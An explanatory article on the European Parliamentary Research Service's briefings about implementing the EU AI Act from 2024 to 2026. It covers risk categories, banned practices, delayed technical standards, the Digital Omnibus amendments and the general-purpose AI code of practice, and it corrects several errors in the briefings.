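# European Parliamentary Research Service briefings on applying the EU AI Act, 2024 to 2026

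## What EPRS is, and its September 2024 briefing on the AI Act

The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) is the European Parliament's in-house research department. Its staff write short background papers for Members of the European Parliament (MEPs), who vote on laws in every field of EU policy but can be expert in only a few. From September 2024, a series of these papers covered the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) as the EU began to apply it. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets common rules for supplying and using AI in the EU. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages over several years. The EU has already amended it. Parliament gave final approval to a set of delays and simplifications on 16 June 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026).

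### The service and its papers

Parliament formed EPRS on 1 November 2013 by bringing together several existing support services, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *About* page. One of its four directorates, the Members' Research Service, produced all the EPRS papers discussed here. That directorate also prepares confidential briefings for MEPs, according to the European Parliament's *Sources* page, so the published papers are only part of the advice they receive.

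The shortest format is the At a glance note, which covers one question in about two pages. An ordinary briefing runs to up to 12 pages, according to Dunn's (2016) guide on a University of Leicester staff blog. An EU Legislation in Progress briefing covers a single bill. It usually describes the purpose of the proposal, what it would change, the earlier law, and the views of stakeholders, national parliaments and the EU's two advisory committees (European Parliamentary Research Service, *EU Legislation in Progress*). EPRS reissues these briefings at key stages of the procedure. It also keeps the Legislative Train Schedule, an online dashboard with an entry for each legislative file, which it updates every month (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Tracking legislation in progress*). A blog, Epthinktank, carries summaries of the papers and sometimes their full text.

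Three researchers wrote the main papers on the Act. Tambiama Madiega covered it while Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, were still negotiating. Madiega's papers include *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (March 2023), *Generative AI and watermarking* (December 2023) and the briefing this section covers, *Artificial intelligence act* (2024). The blog version, *Artificial intelligence act* (2021), still carries its original date of 18 November 2021, but its text is the fourth edition, dated 2 September 2024.

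Tristan Marcelin wrote or co-wrote three At a glance notes in 2025: *AI Act implementation timeline* (June, with Killmayer), *The European Union's AI code of practice* (August, with Apraxine) and *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness* (20 November).

Maria Niestadt wrote *Making Europe an AI continent* (Niestadt, 2025), a briefing of 23 September 2025 on the EU's plans for AI investment. Niestadt then covered the bill to amend the Act in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A summary appeared on the blog on 12 February 2026, and an edition of the full briefing followed in March. Niestadt (2026) also prepared an At a glance note for that month's second plenary session. The *Artificial intelligence act* page in the European Parliament's Legislative Train schedule also carries Niestadt's name. In one place, the page dates Parliament's vote for the Act (523 to 46, with 49 abstentions) to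 March 2023, a year too early. It also dates Madiega's briefing on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test environments for new AI, to June 2022, while Madiega's own list gives March.

The papers carry a standard disclaimer that they are background material for Members and staff, that their content is the "sole responsibility of its author(s)", and that no opinion in them represents an official position of the Parliament. So when a briefing reports that critics find a rule too weak, Parliament has not endorsed that criticism.

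Parliament's policy departments work at the request of committees and other parliamentary bodies, and they often commission outside researchers, according to the European Parliament's page *Policy departments and other sources of expertise available to committees*. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė's *A Digital Omnibus* (2026) is a policy department study that Parliament's internal market committee requested. EPRS needs no request to write an EU Legislation in Progress briefing, because it aims to write one for every substantial proposal. EPRS also occasionally asks independent experts to contribute, according to its page *About EPRS*.

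### Risk categories for AI systems

The fourth edition of Madiega's briefing, which the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* page lists as an EU Legislation in Progress paper, came out a month after the Act entered into force. Because it is a reissue, four of its thirteen pages still describe the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 and the reactions to it, and its account of the final law starts on page 7. The proposal differs importantly from the final Act, which prohibits eight practices instead of four and adds a full set of rules for general-purpose models, on which the proposal had no chapter.

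The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It prohibits the riskiest practices, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. High-risk systems come next and must meet set requirements before companies may sell them in the EU. Some of these are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes that the Act lists in an annex, including hiring, credit scoring, education, border control and the administration of justice. The third category covers systems that could deceive people. Users must know that they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who deploys a deepfake must disclose it. All other systems, such as spam filters, carry no further obligations under the scheme.

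The Act classifies a system as high-risk according to its intended purpose, so text-analysis software that is harmless in a library can be high-risk in a recruitment office. Under what Madiega calls the "filter provision", which Parliament asked for, even a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. This may be because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, or only prepares an assessment. Software that converts CVs into a common layout could qualify. A system that profiles people never qualifies, so software that profiles applicants to rank them remains high-risk.

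The provider, which develops a high-risk system and places it on the market, must put the system through a conformity assessment before sale. Providers usually do this themselves, but an independent "notified body" takes part for some systems, such as certain biometric ones. The requirements cover areas such as testing, training data and cybersecurity, and the provider must keep monitoring the system once it is on the market. The law presumes that a system complies if the provider follows harmonised standards, which are technical documents from the European standards bodies.

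Madiega also lists the fundamental rights impact assessment among the provider's duties, but Article 27 of the Act assigns it to certain deployers (the bodies that use the system). These are chiefly public authorities, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An MEP relying on the briefing could therefore wrongly tell a constituent that the software company, rather than the welfare office using its system, must assess the effect on claimants.

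### General-purpose models and the 10^25 threshold

Because sorting by purpose works badly for a model with no single purpose, the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the kind that underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. It defines them as models trained on large amounts of data that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. These rules apply to the model, while a product built on it is an AI system and also falls under the risk categories. A hiring tool that runs on a GPAI model therefore has to satisfy both parts of the law, with the duties split between the model's provider and the tool's provider.

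All GPAI providers must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Non-EU providers must appoint a representative in the EU. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, including documentation, unless they pose systemic risk.

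Systemic risk is the Act's term for the danger that a model with "high-impact capabilities" could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, through its reach and its foreseeable effects. Providers of such models must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, take corrective measures and protect the model against cyberattack. Article 55 of the Act also requires model evaluation, which Madiega leaves out. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke unwanted behaviour from the model. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show how they meet all these duties.

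The law presumes that a model belongs in this class when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The briefing wrongly expands "FLOPs" as floating-point operations *per second* in both the main text and endnote 17, and the endnote explains the term as a measure of a computer's processing speed. Article 51 of the Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training", which is the total number of operations, however long they take.

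A worked example shows the difference. Suppose a cluster of chips sustains 10^18 operations per second. It reaches the threshold after

10^25 ÷ 10^18 = 10^7 seconds,

and at 86,400 seconds to the day that is about 116 days. A cluster ten times faster needs under 12 days, and one ten times slower needs more than three years. The three machines differ a hundredfold in speed, yet the Act treats the resulting models alike. If 10^25 really were a speed, a developer would need ten million of the first clusters running at once to reach it, and in practice the presumption would catch nobody. The slip is an easy one to make, because engineers commonly write FLOPS for the speed and FLOPs for the count.

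The threshold for models appears to be unchanged. The Commission may adjust it, and may also designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, found to be confined to timing and procedure. The text that Parliament adopted in 2026 also narrows the definition of a "safety component", according to the European Parliament's summary, but that term belongs to the rules for high-risk systems and does not affect the threshold for models.

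### What the critics asked for

Madiega closes the briefing with academic criticism of what it calls the Act's final text. The titles of the main papers show that they were written slightly earlier, about the compromise negotiators reached in December 2023, in the hope of influencing the final drafting or implementation.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor, welcomed the Act but thought the 10^25 threshold was too high and would leave some capable models outside the stricter regime. He also thought the Act was not fully aligned with existing sectoral law, which resulted in "unnecessary and highly detrimental red tape", and he expected substantial compliance costs, especially for small firms that develop narrow AI models. Lowering the threshold would tighten the law and addressing these other concerns would loosen it, but the changes are compatible because they involve different rules. A lower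 threshold would bring more general-purpose models under the stricter regime, while the small firms Hacker had in mind build specialised tools and face the high-risk rules. He also wanted European supervision of remote biometric identification, so that no member state could quietly get round the limits on it.

Cornelia Kutterer objected to more than the choice of number. Kutterer argued that applying the Act would require a robust taxonomy relating a model's risk class to what the model can do, along with an assessment of how open-source models are developing. Training computation is easy to count, and a provider can estimate it before training ends, but two models with the same total can differ widely in ability, and better methods get more out of each operation. The Commission's power to designate individual models partly answers both Hacker and Kutterer, but it would be hard to use consistently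 without something like the taxonomy Kutterer asked for.

Natali Helberger and colleagues, who started from the people AI affects, asked for additional rights that citizens could use against harm from AI, legislation on the environmental impact of training and on workers' rights, and clearer conditions for research organisations using the Act's research exemption. The briefing could have mentioned that the Act contains some individual rights. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Critics of the 2021 proposal, whom Madiega reports at length, had complained that it offered no such route. Helberger and colleagues wanted more than these two articles provide, and most of their list would need new laws.

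### Parliament's powers during implementation

In September 2024, the Commission and the standards bodies had yet to supply much of the Act's practical content. Madiega names several ways for Parliament to monitor this work. MEPs could revive their Intergroup on Artificial Intelligence and Digital, an informal cross-party group, and Parliament could formally object to harmonised standards, delegated acts and implementing acts.

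The briefing lists Parliament's objections side by side, but they differ greatly in force. Parliament can veto delegated acts, which the Commission uses to supplement or amend parts of a law. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, a delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by three more. Implementing acts set uniform conditions for carrying out a law. Parliament can pass a resolution saying that a draft implementing act goes beyond the Commission's powers, and the Commission must then review the draft but may keep it. Parliament can also tell the Commission that a standard falls short of the legal requirements, but the Commission decides whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the reference that gives the standard its legal effect.

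Under the Act, Parliament could therefore block a change to the 10^25 figure, which the Commission would have to make by delegated act, but not the Commission's formal approval of a code of practice, which takes an implementing act.

Parliament soon added a channel that the briefing does not list. In October 2024, Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews that Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei would lead a group of MEPs from the civil liberties, internal market and legal affairs committees to monitor the Act's application. Benifei had been one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act. The group was still active on 4 March 2026, when the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, addressed it in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (2026). Such a group has no veto, but it can question officials while a measure is still in draft, which may be a more useful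 time to intervene on standards and implementing acts.

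## The first bans, the timetable and the late standards, February to June 2025

The bans were the first of the AI Act's main rules to apply, on 2 February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force. The Act's definitions took effect the same day, as did a duty of "AI literacy", which requires organisations to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough.

### The eight banned practices

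In the European Parliament's September 2024 briefing, Madiega lists eight practices. The Act bans AI systems that:

1. use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and impair informed decisions, leading to significant harm;
2. exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, causing significant harm;
3. use biometric data, such as facial features, to work out a person's race, sexuality, religious or philosophical beliefs, politics or trade union membership, though law enforcement bodies may still lawfully label or filter such data;
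4. score people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, where this leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or treatment out of proportion to the behaviour;
5. identify people remotely in "real time" in public spaces for law enforcement, except for specific needs such as finding abduction victims or missing persons, preventing certain imminent threats, or identifying suspects in serious crimes;
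6. assess the risk that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone, except in support of a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity;
7. build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV;
8. infer emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

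Madiega's wording is shorter than the law's, and in places this changes the scope. Under the law, the bans on manipulation and exploitation also cover systems that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so an authority can act before anyone is harmed. The exception for biometric sorting is wider than the briefing suggests, because it covers labelling or filtering any lawfully acquired biometric dataset, including those outside law enforcement.

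The police may use live facial recognition under the Act's exceptions only if their member state has passed a law that meets the Act's safeguards, which include prior approval by a court or an independent authority. Without such a law, even using it to search for a missing person has been illegal since 2 February 2025, according to the *Prohibited practices* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator.

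National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover. Madiega's endnote on fines lists the same maximum for breaches of the Act's data requirements. The Commission's 2021 proposal treated the two alike, but Article 99 of the final Act reserves the highest fines for breaches of the bans and caps fines for most other breaches at €15 million or 3%. The bans applied to companies and public bodies six months before the rules on penalties, so no authority could impose a fine under the Act until 2 August 2025. Member states also had to name their authorities by that date.

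The 2026 amendments added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material.

### The Commission's guidelines

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the bans. The Commission published them on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect, but they were still formally a draft. The Commission explained in its cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), that it would adopt the guidelines once all the translations were ready, and that they would apply only from then. The translations have been available since 29 July 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur.

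The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are more than 130 pages long and are not legally binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines still matter in practice because national authorities will consult them when deciding whether to open a case.

The Commission's guidelines break each ban into conditions that must all be met, which are then applied to the facts of a case. The Commission describes its many examples as "merely indicative", so a company whose product resembles a permitted example still has to check the facts of its own case. Most systems that fall under an exception to a ban are high-risk under the Act.

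The ban on social scoring has three conditions. Someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The resulting score must be one that leads, or could lead, to treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in a context unrelated to the source of the data. The Commission's proposal had limited this ban to public authorities, but the final version also covers private firms.

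The Commission reads several of these terms broadly. Treatment can be "unfavourable" without causing any particular harm, as when a score singles people out for extra fraud inspections. An organisation that buys its scores from another company can still break the ban. The ban can also apply when a human makes the decision, if the score plays a sufficiently important part in the outcome.

Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, reported two examples from the guidelines that show how the Commission distinguishes unacceptable social scoring from lawful scoring. The Commission treats it as unacceptable when an insurer uses people's spending and other financial information to decide whether they are eligible for life insurance, but it accepts credit scoring that complies with EU and national law. Both systems evaluate people from data gathered over time and can lead to a refusal, but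 they differ in how relevant the data are to the decision. Income and debts bear directly on whether someone will repay a loan, while spending habits come from a context that has little to do with life insurance.

The ban on emotion recognition depends mainly on whose emotions the system tracks. A call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but it may use voice recognition to detect anger in customers, for example to help staff cope with difficult calls. The Commission bases the ban on the imbalance of power at work and in education, and extends it to job applicants for the same reason. It makes a narrow exception for software that analyses employees' emotions for their own training, provided the results never reach the human resources department or affect the working relationship.

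The customer system is legal but still regulated. It counts as high-risk, and the Act has separate transparency rules for emotion recognition.

The guidelines also limit what counts as inferring an emotion. The ban covers software that concludes from a smile that a person is happy, but not software that only detects the smile. Fatigue and pain are physical states, so a system that warns a tired driver is allowed. The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, which includes a person's face, voice, posture and typing rhythm. An employer could therefore use software that judges mood from the wording of staff emails without breaking this ban, though other laws, such as data protection law, would still apply.

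This last limit is open to challenge because the wording of the ban does not mention biometric data. The Commission took the requirement from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system", arguing that the rules should have a consistent scope. This reading is reasonable, but the Court of Justice could decide that lawmakers left biometric data out of the ban on purpose.

EPRS appears to have published no paper devoted to the guidelines. Madiega's briefing predates them and mentions only that they were expected. The main text of the June 2025 note on the Act's timetable has one sentence on Article 96, which describes the Commission's general task but not the guidelines' content. An MEP who relied on these two papers would know that the Act bans emotion recognition at work, but not that the Commission thinks text analysis falls outside the ban.

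### The timetable as of June 2025

Madiega had given the Act's deadlines as periods after its entry into force. In *AI Act implementation timeline*, Marcelin and Killmayer turned them into calendar dates and expected the Act to be fully effective by 2027. The table combines these dates with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the deadlines in the Act.

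| Original date | Rules starting to apply | Guidelines, codes and standards due alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the eight bans | Guidelines on the bans and on the definition of an AI system, both published in February 2025 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models; EU and national governance; penalties, except fines for GPAI providers | GPAI code of practice, due by 2 May 2025; standards for high-risk systems, due by 30 April 2025 |
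| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, transparency duties and enforcement | Guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, due by 2 February 2026; the standards had to be ready before this date |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products (Annex I) | Standards, as for Annex III systems |

The supporting documents were supposed to be published before the rules they explain took effect, so that companies had time to adapt. The guidelines on the bans came out two days after the bans took effect. The GPAI code missed its deadline but came out in July 2025, shortly before the GPAI rules applied. The delay to the standards was much longer and had larger effects.

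### What a harmonised standard does

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are general. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but does not specify what is appropriate for a given product or how to test it. Harmonised standards are meant to supply this detail. The Commission requests them from two European standards bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them.

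A draft first goes out for "enquiry", when national standards bodies and stakeholders comment on it, and then normally to a formal vote. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks it against the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and if satisfied has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard brings the legal presumption of conformity only after that, and an authority that disputes conformity then has to show why.

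Providers may comply in other ways, but they then have to work out and defend their own methods. Under Article 43 of the Act, a provider of a high-risk biometric system can assess the system itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which the Commission can write as a substitute. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system.

Marcelin and Killmayer cite advice from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, that the standards had to be published before the high-risk rules took effect in August 2026. Companies need time to redesign their testing and paperwork around a new standard, so one published in July 2026 would have met that condition but been of little use.

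### Missed deadlines

An endnote in the September 2024 EPRS briefing gives the deadline for the standards as January 2025, while the June 2025 note gives 30 April 2025. The April date comes from the Commission's formal request of May 2023, so the deadline did not slip between the two papers. The January date was already outdated when the briefing appeared, and probably comes from an earlier draft of the request.

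Soon after the Act's adoption, the Joint Research Centre warned that drafting of the standards was slower than expected and that the committees found it hard to agree even on their scope. By June 2025 the standards bodies had missed the April deadline, and Marcelin and Killmayer cited press reports that the work would run into 2026. The current version of their note, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* page of 21 October 2026, records that the Commission extended the deadline to August 2025 and that the standards bodies missed that one too.

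In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the formal vote on delayed standards that pass the enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. It saves time but lowers quality somewhat, because comments made during a successful enquiry have to wait for the standard's next version.

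In January 2026 the Commission was also drafting interim guidelines in case the standards came too late, according to the CADE Project's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. The Commission can use guidelines to explain what it expects of companies, but they carry no presumption of conformity. Common specifications would carry one, and Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt them if the standards bodies fail to deliver on time.

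The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, eventually postponed companies' deadlines under the high-risk rules to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites the late standards as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The updated EPRS note dates the regulation's adoption to 29 May 2026, probably an error for 29 June, the date the official text from the Council of the European Union (2026) gives for the Council's decision.

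### The standards in late 2026

Only one harmonised standard was in place by the October 2026 update. This standard, EN 18286, describes the quality management system that Article 17 requires of high-risk providers, meaning the internal procedures, responsibilities and records a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI. A company can follow the standard and still have no agreed measure of whether its system is robust or secure enough, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstated its effect in July by declaring that "This standard changes everything". The standard gained its legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the reference, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

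JTC 21 had published 18 documents and had 35 in development, according to a 2026 fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. But the published documents include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, which do not give high-risk providers a presumption of conformity.

The standards that deal with the systems themselves are further behind. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry in May 2026. The draft on cybersecurity went out the same month, and its publication is planned for January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page. The draft on logging, the automatic record of what a system does, reached enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after its due date. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date.

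The new dates therefore leave little slack. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to publication in the Official Journal. If the logging standard keeps to its schedule and takes as long, it will gain legal effect around the start of September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules apply. Another delay like the last one would push it well past the start of those rules.

The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models by October 2026. It points providers to the code of practice instead, but according to the updated EPRS note, only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity.

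Critics have also objected to who controls the process and who takes part in it. Madiega's briefing reports a 2021 objection that the Act hands regulatory power to private bodies with little democratic oversight, and a later warning that standard-setting might leave out representative groups of stakeholders. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions, took up a related concern and called on the Commission to make the drafting of the AI standards more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

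## The code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to August 2025

When the duties for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models began on 2 August 2025, a code of practice took the place of harmonised standards, which were not yet available. Article 56 of the Act required the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises GPAI models, to facilitate the drafting of a code covering at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 applies to GPAI providers in general, and Article 55 only to providers of models with systemic risk.

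EPRS published two At a glance notes on the subject. *AI and copyright* (Marcelin and Cassetti, April 2025) explained the copyright rules that the code would have to put into practice. In August, Marcelin and Apraxine described the finished code.

### What the code does in law

Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must meet the legal duties it covers whether or not they sign. A provider that signs can use the code to show that it meets those duties, and the European Commission then focuses on checking whether it follows the code. A provider that does not sign must show compliance by other means and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects it to explain how those measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the code. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access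 to their models.

Signatories can withdraw at any time. They can also opt out of a chapter, but they then lose the benefit of the code for the duties that chapter covers.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence" that a provider has met its obligations.

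When the August note appeared, the Commission could still have strengthened the code's status. The original Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give the code "general validity" within the EU. Marcelin and Apraxine explain that a committee of member-state experts could have rejected the draft act by a qualified majority. Approval would probably have made the code the recognised yardstick across the EU, but because the Act did not define general validity, it was unclear whether non-signatories would have had to follow the code.

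The Digital Omnibus on AI abolished this power, apparently before the Commission had used it. The official text from the Council of the European Union says that codes of practice do not need formal approval because they have "limited legal effect". The change took effect when the regulation entered into force, on 27 July 2026 according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Readers can easily miss the change because the EU AI Act web page *Article 56* prints the new paragraph and the repealed one together. The Commission can still write common rules by implementing act under Article 56(9) if it finds a code inadequate.

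### Drafting and the missed deadline

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024 and held the opening plenary online on 30 September. Marcelin and Apraxine date the start of drafting to July, but the working groups began only in October. There were four groups, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the others with assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and governing it within companies.

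Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text. They published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and participants commented on each one. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, GPAI providers, the companies that the rules would bind, also had their own workshops with the chairs in every round. The chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream industry only after the third draft, so other participants lacked this access to the drafters for most of the process.

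EPRS and the Commission give different figures for participation. Marcelin and Apraxine write that the first round of drafting had nearly 1,400 participants and attribute the figure to the Commission, but the Commission counted nearly 1,000 at the opening plenary. The larger figure most likely covers the whole drafting process. In a closing message to participants, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office reported more than 1,400 stakeholders "involved in the drafting process" and over 1,600 responses across the three drafts.

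The experts missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, and the final version came out on 10 July. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) blames the delay on stakeholders who pushed back against the text. On 1 August the Commission published its opinion that the code was adequate, which allowed providers to rely on it. The AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the code separately and reached the same conclusion.

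The Commission also published guidelines on 18 July 2025 to help companies work out whether the GPAI duties apply to them. Under them, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. A model trained with that much computation only to transcribe speech would not count, because it does one narrow task. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a GPAI provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so most businesses that adapt a model for their own product do not take on these duties.

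### Copyright and the opt-out

Developers collect much of their training data with web crawlers, programs that move across the web and save what they find. Copying a protected work normally requires the rights-holder's permission, but the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes two exceptions for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, provided they have lawful access. Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose unless the rights-holder has expressly refused (the "opt-out"), for example by machine-readable means. Commercial AI developers rely mainly on Article 4.

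Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act builds on this opt-out by requiring GPAI providers to have a copyright policy that covers opt-outs in particular. A recital extends this duty to models trained outside the EU if the provider places them on the EU market. The Commission published a template for the public summary of training content in July 2025.

Marcelin and Cassetti slightly overstate Article 53(1)(c) when they describe it as a duty to comply with copyright law. The Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with that law, and the code helps them show that they have one. The code's copyright chapter states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law. A signatory can therefore satisfy the AI Office and still lose an infringement case in a national court.

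Much of the April note concerns legal questions the code could not settle. The exceptions cover copying and extraction, but a chatbot that reproduces substantial parts of a book may also infringe the author's separate right to communicate the work to the public. Developers may keep copies for as long as mining requires, but they might also want them later to evaluate the model. The meaning of "machine-readable" is also disputed. Marcelin and Cassetti cite a German ruling that an opt-out in ordinary language, such as a website's terms of use, qualifies, but the Hamburg court decided that case on the research exception and commented on the opt-out only in passing. In December 2025 the appeal court found that the terms had not been machine-readable when the copying took place in 2021.

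According to a December 2024 Council summary cited in the note, several member states thought that AI training went beyond the exceptions, but most saw no need for new legislation yet. The note presents the code as a possible intermediate step before a review of the Directive "set by law for June 2026", but the Directive makes that month the earliest date for a review and sets no deadline.

### The robots.txt measure

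The code contains 40 measures, five of them on copyright. Marcelin and Apraxine use copyright to show why the drafters struggled to satisfy everyone, because rights-holders wanted strict technical rules while GPAI providers wanted more freedom. The two authors cite Measure 1.3, on respecting opt-outs when crawling the web, as an example.

The measure relies first on robots.txt, a text file that a website's owner places at the top level of the site. The file names crawlers and lists the parts of the site that each should avoid. A newspaper could use it to exclude GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, from the whole site while admitting Google's search crawler. The file doesn't physically prevent a crawler from copying articles, as IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* points out, so the system depends on crawlers following its instructions. Signatories commit to using only crawlers that do,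 which gives the AI Office a specific commitment to check.

Rights-holders object that the file protects websites rather than individual works. A photographer whose picture appears in the newspaper cannot edit the newspaper's file, and a musician whose songs are on a streaming platform cannot edit the platform's. If the site's owner allows the crawler, the creator's wishes have no effect. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, makes the same criticism, so the objection does not come only from those who want payment for training data.

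The file also distinguishes between crawlers, not uses, so a publisher can appear in search results and stay out of training data only if the company uses separate names for the two purposes. The code encourages but does not require signatories that run search engines to make sure an opt-out from training does not harm a site's place in their search index.

The code also leaves a gap for datasets compiled by others, which may already contain the photograph when a signatory uses them. Earlier drafts would have required checks on such datasets, but the drafters removed the requirement after criticism from all categories of stakeholders, according to COMMUNIA. The final text says only that ordinary copyright law still applies to this material.

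The second part of Measure 1.3 addresses some of these complaints. Signatories must also respect other machine-readable protocols, such as image metadata, which can stay with an image when it moves to another site. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had required only "best efforts", and the final version made this a full commitment. But the commitment covers only protocols that a standards organisation has adopted, or that are state of the art, widely used by rights-holders and generally agreed in talks at EU level. Rights-holders had not agreed on a replacement for robots.txt, and Marcelin and Apraxine cite a researcher who listed six alternatives. The stronger commitment therefore had little practical effect at first. The Commission began consulting on protocols in December 2025, as SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving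 rights* (2025) reported.

COMMUNIA also complained that the final code had dropped every commitment to public disclosure, which is an overstatement. Publishing a summary of the copyright policy is optional, but signatories do commit to publishing information about their crawlers and how they handle opt-outs, and they must offer rights-holders automatic notice of changes.

### The safety and security chapter

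The transparency chapter has three measures, centred on a standard form for documenting a model. The August note hardly describes the safety and security chapter, which is for providers of models with systemic risk and contains the remaining 32 measures, four-fifths of the total.

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which sets out how it will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept and who is responsible. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

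The company then identifies the model's risks. It must always consider four: loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights, and develop scenarios for how each harm could happen.

The company then evaluates what the model can do and how it tends to behave, using methods such as adversarial testing and studies of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. It must normally also bring in independent external evaluators. It combines the results with other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.

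The company compares these estimates with risk levels it has defined in advance, mostly in terms of capabilities. Suppose it has decided not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen unless strong safeguards are in place. If tests show that the model falls just short of this ability, the company must still allow a safety margin, because the testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability. If the risk is unacceptable with the margin included, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead.

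Safeguards can include filtering the training data, blocking dangerous requests and restricting access to vetted users. The company must also protect the model from theft, unless the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. Before releasing the model, the company compiles its evidence and reasoning in a model report for the AI Office. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith.

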